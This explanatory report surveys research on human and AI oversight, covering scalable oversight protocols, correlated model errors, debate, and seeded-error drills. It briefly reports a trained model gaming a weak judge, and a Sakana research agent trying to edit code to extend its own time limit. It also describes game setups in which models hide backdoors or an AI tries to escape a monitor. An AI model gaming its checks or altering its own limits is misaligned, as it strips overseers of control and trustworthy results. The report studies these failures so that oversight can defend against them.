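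Among doses that required a double check, those that got one had about the same error rate as those that didn't. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, so the required ones used about 355 hours of nursing time.

Double checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. For doses that didn't require a check, the odds of an error were 29% lower if a second nurse took part. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so her colleague knows what to look for. Or perhaps more careful nurses ask more often. The observers didn't assign checks at random, so the results can't separate these explanations. The 36 independent checks were also too few to show whether they work better than primed ones. Hospital records wouldn't answer that question either, since, as *Nurses’ Adherence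 to Double‐Checking* points out, a record that a check was completed doesn't show that it was independent.

### Nine wrong citations and two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California, false citations passed through two law firms without anyone checking them, according to a 2025 order for the Central District of California. The firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, both represented the plaintiff. In April 2025 they submitted the citations in a ten-page brief to Michael Wilner, who later wrote the order. Wilner is a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes about evidence.

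A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline with legal citations and sent it to K&L Gates. The lawyers there used the material in the brief. They didn't know that it came from an AI system, and they didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities didn't exist.

The brief looked as if several lawyers had vetted it, but none of them had checked the citations. The lawyers at K&L Gates probably thought the research was a colleague's. They might have checked it if they had known where it came from, and Wilner criticized the first lawyer for not telling them.

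Wilner found the problem because he looked up the cases. One case was real, but a long quotation attributed to it, which strongly supported the plaintiff's position, was fabricated. Confirming that the case existed would not have been enough to catch this. An expert reader might not have suspected the citations, because they weren't far wrong about the law. Wilner wrote that they had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included them in a judicial order.

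A quick check could have prevented this. A lawyer who picked five of the 27 citations at random and compared them with the original decisions would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the nine wrong ones.

The firms' first attempt to fix the brief also failed. Wilner emailed them about two citations he couldn't confirm, and later that day K&L Gates sent a revised brief that removed those two but still contained about six other errors. The lawyers had apparently assumed that the two he named were the only ones. Wilner learned about the AI tools only after he demanded a fuller explanation. He threw out the briefs, refused the plaintiff's requests for evidence and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

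### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A team that can't spare more people might add AI reviewers instead. They don't get tired or defer to a senior colleague, but they may all have learned the same misconceptions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to share wrong answers, but the more accurate models also tended to share them even when they came from different companies.

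Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues measure how far agreement exceeds chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

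A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike some earlier measures, this one counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher (51% to 41%) on a multiple-choice version of the test that had an answer key. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it is judging will mark the resulting error correct, so choosing a reviewer from another company may help less than people expect.

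Both papers found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that newer models will be more alike. But part of this trend could come from the tests. As models improve, a larger share of the questions they still get wrong have a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, and good models would give the same "wrong" answer to those. Both papers are from 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

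The newer evidence is consistent with it but doesn't measure change over time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. That is much higher than 60%, but the questions and models were different. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time.

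At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems for the paper's interpretation that the group "knows" nearly all the answers.

A second model can still help despite shared errors, because a disagreement can be a warning even when both models are wrong. At the 60% rate, two models that failed on exactly the same questions would still give different answers to 40% of them. A person who investigated every disagreement could catch those errors. The danger is that people treat agreement as confirmation, like the developer who felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers.

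### AI auditors that trust good news

Models can also make the same mistakes because one reads the other's findings. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked AI models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions and gave them notes like those an automated code analyser produces. Some notes were true, and others were false claims that a safety check was present or missing. The models could test any of these claims by reading the function.

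A DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False warnings did not reduce its accuracy on repaired functions. It correctly cleared 79% of them when given false warnings that a check was missing, compared with 67% when given true notes. The warnings seem to have led the model to look for the check and find it, while the assurances led it to look elsewhere. It disputed at least 80% of the false warnings but as few as 28% of the false assurances.

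Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven other models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Four of the seven found a significantly smaller share of flaws when given false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of any model in the study. Two models flagged most functions as vulnerable regardless of the notes. They seemed unaffected by false assurances at first, but one of them lost 11 points on a later set of functions.

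The models could often have spotted the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to check each note separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. On a new set of functions, its detection rate rose from 54% to 66% when it was given the results of such checks before the audit. A second model's rate rose by only six percentage points, which could be chance.

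In an early test, telling the DeepSeek model to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to work even better, with a gain of 18 points. On other functions, the gain was only eight points and could have been chance. Liu and Gao chose that instruction because it did best of the four they tried, so luck probably inflated the early result.

This pattern resembles the omission errors that people make with automated aids. It is also a reason to be wary of showing an AI reviewer that the tests passed or that a colleague approved the change. But Liu and Gao's notes contained claims about particular lines of code, so a general statement of approval might have a weaker effect.

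### The mammography trial

In Swedish breast cancer screening, radiologists supported by AI found a larger share of cancers than two radiologists working without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared AI-supported reading with the standard practice of having two radiologists read each scan, in a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers, and standard reading found 73.8% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the improvement didn't come from raising more false alarms.

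According to Lund University, which took part in the trial, the AI system gave each scan a cancer risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single radiologist. That is about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, which matches the 44% fall in workload.

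The arrangement probably worked partly because the software and the radiologists missed different cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the same version of the software on past scans from Norway. The software gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found and 45% of those found only between screenings. The second figure is much lower, so the software missed some of the same cancers as the radiologists, but far from all of them. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time of the scan.

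The risk score also directed the second radiologist to the scans where another opinion was most likely to matter. If the Norwegian percentages held in Sweden, about one in 16 of the top-scoring scans would have contained cancer, compared with one in 125 overall. That higher rate should have made cancers easier to notice.

The marks may have helped too. Like the warnings in Liu and Gao's experiment, they gave the reader something specific to check, and the evidence was in the same image. A low score could instead have reassured the single reader and made them less careful. The trial introduced scores and marks together, so its overall results don't show how much each contributed.

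Another Swedish trial suggests that the software's different abilities can help even when radiologists don't see its results. In that trial, the software acted as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists plus the software did better than conventional reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the same trial, one radiologist plus the software found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

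The gap between 80.5% and 73.8% probably overstates how many more dangerous cancers AI-supported reading caught. Each percentage is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found then or before the next screening. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0. But HealthDay (2026) reports that 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. So AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared later, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found in time, or that would never have caused harm. Even judged by the cancers that appeared between screenings, AI-supported reading did at least as well as two radiologists, with little more than half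 the reading.

A better model wouldn't necessarily catch more of what the first reviewer missed. In the Norwegian data, a newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87%. For the cancers that screening had missed, the figure stayed at about 45%.

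## What have scalable oversight experiments found about chains of checkers?

One or two extra levels of checking often help people judge AI work, but no published experiment appears to have tested a long chain of checkers that includes people. Much of the evidence comes from AI models judging other models on questions with known answers, so it is more useful for designing a chain than for predicting how people would behave in one.

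In a chain of checkers, each checker checks the next one, rather than all of them reviewing the same work. Suppose a company trusts model A and has built a slightly stronger model, B, that it doesn't yet trust. Staff use A to look for faults in B's work. If B passes, they use B to examine C, which is slightly stronger than B. Each checker examines a model only slightly stronger than itself, even though the staff could never have judged the last model directly. But if A wrongly passes B, then B's approval gives little reason to trust C, and the staff may not be able to tell.

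### Many easy steps or a few hard ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers and picks one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides harmful behaviour in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a fictional AI system tries to escape from the company that built it, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides the outcome.

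Each model received two scores per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseer's score is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same score as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one 400 points behind wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured roughly by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

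Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of ability adds one point of skill to either role. Suppose also that the game favours overseers, so that one who faces an opponent of equal ability has a 400-point advantage and wins 10 times in 11. If n equal steps divide the gap and all of them must succeed, the chance of success is

[1 + 10^((800/n − 400)/400)]^(−n).

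| Steps | Ability gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9% |

Smaller steps make each check easier, but even the easiest check fails one time in 11, so every extra step adds another chance of failure. In this example, four steps work best, and 20 easy steps do no better than one hard one. If the game gave overseers no advantage, one step would succeed 1% of the time and four steps only 0.3%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in that case. Their formula also implies that the best step size never falls much below 174 points, however strongly the game favours the overseer.

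With the best number of steps for each of the four real games, the estimated success rate at a gap of 400 points was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes debate as the most successful of the four, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games.

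These figures are extrapolations to a 400-point gap, since the weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart. The experiments also tested one step at a time, with opponents playing assigned roles. Encouragingly, although stronger models wrote more working backdoors, those backdoors were no harder to detect.

The calculation covers only accumulation. It treats the steps as independent and allows no recovery, because one failure ruins the chain. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink. Shared blind spots would help. If the four steps in the example always succeeded or failed together, the whole chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%. Shared misses weaken a group of reviewers, but nested oversight needs every step to work, so it is better if the failures are concentrated in the same few chains. Carry-over would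 hurt, since a model that passed with a minor flaw might be a worse overseer at the next step.

### Judging a critique of a critique

Another way to build a chain is to have people judge a critique of the work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested the first link of such a chain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a version of GPT-4 to point out faults in code, then tested it on programs in which contractors had hidden bugs. The critic caught substantially more of the bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although these reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

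The critic also reported more nonexistent bugs, which could lead an overseer to reject sound code. Contractors who started with the critic's comments and could add or delete some were about as thorough as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person who read the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Without a critique, second raters did so for 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Some raters may also have accepted a criticism that was wrong.

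Since a critique can be wrong, someone has to check it too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that checking gets easier at each level. A long proof is hard to check, but a critique of it identifies the steps that matter, and a critique of that critique narrows the question further.

In the first test, people judged other people's work. Thirty-two graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. One person answered a question, another critiqued two such answers by comparing them and giving their own, and a third compared two of those critiques. In maths, accuracy rose from 66% for a single answer to 83% for a critique and 91% for a critique of a critique. One more level brought it to 94%. People at the higher levels took about as much time as those at the lower ones, and often less.

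A critique of a critique draws on the work of five people, so Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took about the same total effort.

| Exam | One answer | Vote of answers | Vote of critiques | Critique of a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66% | 82% | 87% | 91% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| English reading | 49% | 56% | 61% | 61% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 78% | 77% | 80% |
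| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 85% | 86% |

The critique of a critique never did worse than a vote, but it beat a vote of critiques by at most four percentage points, or fewer than three of the 64 questions in each exam. Most of the improvement over a single answer seems to come from having more people work on the question.

When people judged AI output, checking helped less at the third level than at the first two. The same graduates took harder maths and English tests, on which two Qwen models outscored them. People who compared two AI answers were on average about five points more accurate than the AI answers. They had a similar lead when they compared two AI critiques, but a lead of only about two points when they compared two AI critiques of critiques. In three of the four combinations of test and model, people were less accurate at this third level than at the second. These differences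 amount to a few questions each, so they don't prove that a third level is harmful, but they give little reason to add one.

Wen and colleagues also left out questions that the model always got wrong. Both AI answers to such a question contain an error, so the experiment did not test the errors that would be hardest for people to catch.

AI models judging AI did worst. In most settings, their critiques were barely more accurate than the first answers, if at all. On hard questions, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (small by current standards) gave the right answer 56% of the time when one of two answers was right, and 1% of the time when both were wrong. Further levels of critique hardly changed the 1% figure.

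The experiments with people tested human judgement, but in favourable conditions. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question, and the AI answers they judged were wrong between a third and a half of the time, far more often than a good agent's work would be.

### Two models arguing in front of a judge

A critic can invent a fault without being challenged, so debate adds an opponent, on the theory that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

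In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. The judges chose between two answers. A tool checked the debaters' quotations against the story, so the judges knew which were genuine.

| Judge | No help | One AI adviser, wrong half the time | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
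| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The second result is a problem for everyday oversight because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person who uses AI at work is usually deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The developer at the online shop, for example, heard only from the agent that had written the code.

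Debate has done less well without checked quotations from a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, a change unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

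The improvement from 41% to 58% is less impressive than it sounds, because each judge chose between two statements and could have reached 50% by tossing a coin. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, and with so few, 58% isn't clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues got a firmer result when they combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones. These groups were right 65% of the time, up from 46% before the debate. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before they talked and 62% afterwards.

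The effect of debate varied widely among AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels of seven and told each judge to start from a true or a false belief. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones (17% against 9%). On panels of different models, they abandoned wrong answers more often (28% against 11%). Variety among checkers may therefore affect how they argue as well as which errors they miss. But the judges were assigned their beliefs, so their reluctance to change answers may be a poor guide to how people behave when they hold a view of their own.

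A judge's verdicts can also change the work it later receives. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems by rewarding it whenever the judge, a weaker Gemini model, accepted its answer. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising, because the model was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept. When a second player criticized each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was slightly higher (74.7% against 72.6%).

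The weaker model never changed during training, so a check can get worse even if the checker doesn't tire. This resembles the loop that Mitchell and colleagues feared, in which lax approvals train agents to produce work that gets lax approval. Debate slowed the deterioration only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, critics wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right, so the judge rejected good work instead of approving bad work.

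*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that debate is too demanding for a weak judge. It proposes that the two models instead cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a simpler question that the judge can check.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate is supposed to make long arguments manageable because the honest debater can point the judge to the one step that is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that the honest debater often can't find that step. In debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

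One of their examples uses prime numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a huge number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of those statements must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would need to know roughly where a factor lies. No computer may be able to find that out, in which case she can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

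In the physics arguments, the debater chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. They then build on that claim and repeat the process, without needing to know which claims are false. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand.

A long dishonest argument can look much like an honest one to a judge. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 at random will find it 2% of the time. Judges can't just reject every long argument, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano found that judges would often have to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater, and thought this was probably too much to expect. Similarly, after a coding agent makes 1,000 changes to a shop's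 software, the accounts might fail to balance even though every change looks fine.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, labels its probability too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At the last level, a person judges a claim small enough to check. The prover gains points only by being right about the direction of the estimator's errors.

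Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. A dishonest prover can therefore no longer gain by hiding a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself.

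The proof assumes that an honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim and that its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for that claim to be false.

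An argument that needs all of its 20 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 20, so a 1% doubt about each could become a 20% doubt about the conclusion. Chains in which every step must be right have this form, and the protocol works poorly for them. It guarantees an honest prover a score of 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/160,000 if ρ is 20. The smaller this score, the more computation the estimator needs to keep a dishonest prover's score below it.

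If no stable argument exists, the prover loses even when its conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, but it means the protocol builds in some under-trust. The main theorem in an earlier version of their paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of them found and corrected the mistake.

The proof also assumes that the person at the last level judges correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* relaxes this assumption in a different protocol. That protocol's guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Fatigue and misplaced trust would raise the second rate, which can't be derived mathematically and has to be measured for each application.

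### One step per person

Ought, a research organisation, tested how well people judge the pieces of an argument when nobody sees the whole. Ought (2018) describes Mosaic and Relay, two web applications it built for splitting problems among people. Some pieces of a problem are easy to hand over. For example, *solving math problems by relay* mentions a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the problem it was for.

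Arguments about a text were harder to divide. Ought (2020) describes an experiment in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotations. The claim was accepted only if the judges accepted every step.

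On the 49 arguments with enough verdicts, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Their accuracy was 69%, compared with 55% when people saw only the claim. However, Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the data, and two other plausible rules gave 55% and 59%. The chosen rule used roughly the lowest rating any judge gave to a step, so one sceptical judge could get an argument rejected.

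Wrong rejections accumulate under such a rule, just as misses do elsewhere. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so if judges wrongly reject 19% of sound steps, only about 41% of true claims would survive, which is close to what happened.

Under a more lenient rule, nine false claims got through. In eight of these cases, the judges didn't notice that a crucial piece of evidence was missing. For example, one argument showed that a reviewer was glad a film had reached audiences outside China, but the claim was that the reviewer was glad about its political message. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations. The judges' mistake is like an error of omission with an automated aid.

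*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar problem for AI safety research. Splitting up the work helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and they may not be. To decide whether a new model is safe, someone may have to judge how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the model's safety.

Ought's experiment used human judges, whose verdicts varied widely even on the same step. It measured how well they could assess unfamiliar evidence, but it didn't give them a reliable AI system to get used to, so it can't show how their trust would have changed.

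### People checking an AI checker

*EduPanel* (2026) tested trust more directly by planting errors in the verdicts of an AI checker, a panel of three AI agents that evaluates teaching videos. Experts who reviewed the verdicts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct verdicts. They caught a larger share of the false positives (51%) than of the false negatives (40%).

Noticing an error often didn't lead to a correction. The experts had also rated the videos and could revise their ratings after seeing the panel's. They revised 21% of ratings where the panel was wrong and 17% where it was right, so their doubts about the panel's rating had little effect on whether they revised their own.

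A second checker is useful even if they catch only 40% of the errors the first one missed. If an AI checker missed 20% of a coding agent's errors and a person caught 40% of those, 12% of the agent's errors would get past both. But about a quarter of the expert ratings in the *EduPanel* experiment concerned planted errors, and people might catch a smaller share if errors were rarer.

There isn't yet enough evidence from real use to settle this question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also found no research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

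## Which working arrangements keep trust errors from building up?

The most promising arrangement is to leave routine actions to automated checks and save people's attention for a few decisions that are important or hard to undo. No published trial appears to have tested this or any other arrangement over a whole chain of decisions with human overseers. Researchers have tried most remedies only on single decisions, and at least one remedy made people more confident without making them noticeably more accurate.

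### Fewer approvals and planted errors

If overseers check less carefully the more they approve, asking them less often should help. An automated check can review the routine actions, and fatigue doesn't affect it. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers approved most of them. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so people may pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge.

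The drawback is that nobody sees the errors the automated check misses. The user may be the best person to catch some of them, such as the actions that Anthropic's classifier wrongly treated as having the user's consent. Yan's experiment showed that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions either.

A team that changes its approval process needs to know whether people now catch more errors. It can test this with seeded errors, which are mistakes added on purpose, but not with approval rates. Airports use the same method in baggage screening, where software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices.

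*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar exercise for people who work with AI. In a reliance drill, an organization secretly adds mistakes to an AI system's output, and users pass if they notice and reject them. The system can often produce the mistakes itself. GPT-4o mini usually answered a question about a heart condition correctly, but with hidden instructions to mislead, it gave a wrong answer and a plausible explanation.

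The closest existing practice is companies sending their staff fake scam emails as a test. Hunter and colleagues suggest a warning for people who fail a drill, then a training course if they keep failing. If many people fail, the organization should consider changing the workflow or removing the AI system.

Drills also carry risks. A planted mistake could cause real harm, so managers might have to avoid running drills during emergencies, and in nuclear command drills are safe only in a training environment. Staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial.

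In a chain, the agent might also build on a seeded error that the overseer has accepted. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the displayed text of the command. Other teams could withdraw the error as soon as someone approves it.

Measuring a catch rate accurately takes many seeded errors. If an overseer catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. A team would need about 80 seeded errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% in the morning to 60% in the afternoon. If one in every 20 outputs contains a seeded error, that means 3,200 outputs across the two periods, so it makes more sense to pool results across a team than to grade individuals.

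Seeding also makes errors more common. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time, adding an error to every twentieth output roughly doubles the rate. People tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so drills could improve checking while they last, and their results could overstate how well people check at other times. Drills could also cause more false alarms, as bursts of frequent targets did in the laboratory searches, so whoever runs a drill should also count how much correct work people reject.

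### Checkpoints, records and reruns

To keep an error from carrying over, someone has to find it before the agent builds on it or does something irreversible. Passi and Singh distinguish two ways to control an agent in advance. Configuration limits what it can do, and guidance tells it what to do. Jason Lemkin's instruction to freeze all changes was guidance, whereas withholding permission to delete the database would have been configuration.

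A checkpoint before an irreversible step should therefore be a technical barrier that the agent can't alter. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from Sakana AI that was supposed to stop experiments when they ran out of time. In testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the time limit.

Even a secure checkpoint does little if the overseer can't tell what she is approving. In one study that Passi and Singh discuss, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Few overseers would want to read that much to check two city names.

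A short record of the agent's choices would be more useful. The agent or its software should write it during the work, because people may later leave the agent out of their own accounts, as most participants in the analyst trial did.

Checking the result alone can miss a bad choice. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the laboratory's test. Researchers found the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Running the same code on other flies might also have exposed it.

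Once a team knows which choices the agent made, it can rerun the work with the alternatives. The four choices in the analyst trial gave 16 combinations, but ten such choices would give 1,024. Changing one choice at a time takes five runs for four choices and 11 for ten, although this can miss choices that matter only in combination. Asking the agent to repeat the work is a poor substitute, because it may well make the same choices again. Reruns also can't test an assumption nobody has identified, such as the one about tax at the online shop.

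### A better display that caught no more errors

Records help only if people can find errors in them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people review the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on its user's behalf and records its plan, actions and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

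In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". One participant believed an incorrect log, which listed three items in a shopping cart when there were only two.

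The second study compared three summaries of an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 12 with the written answer and 15 with the list. The list also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. But each format was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference.

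People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried out each one correctly.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for four. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

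| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants accepted two more right answers, as they caught the same number of wrong ones as before. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the evidence that confidence rose is only a little stronger. If confidence did rise, that could be harmful in a chain, because someone who is confident in a wrong answer has less reason to return to it later.

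The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Participants could also search the web and often redid the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar than they would be in everyday use.

The list of assumptions seems more promising than the ticks, and some participants in the second study used it to find errors. At the online shop, the developer could have questioned the assumption "stored prices include tax" if the agent had listed it. But the agent would have listed it only if it had recognized that it was making an assumption.

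### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers are less likely to make the same mistake if each forms a view before seeing anyone else's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI recommendation, such as asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations can also reduce over-reliance without these designs, although most earlier experiments had not shown this.

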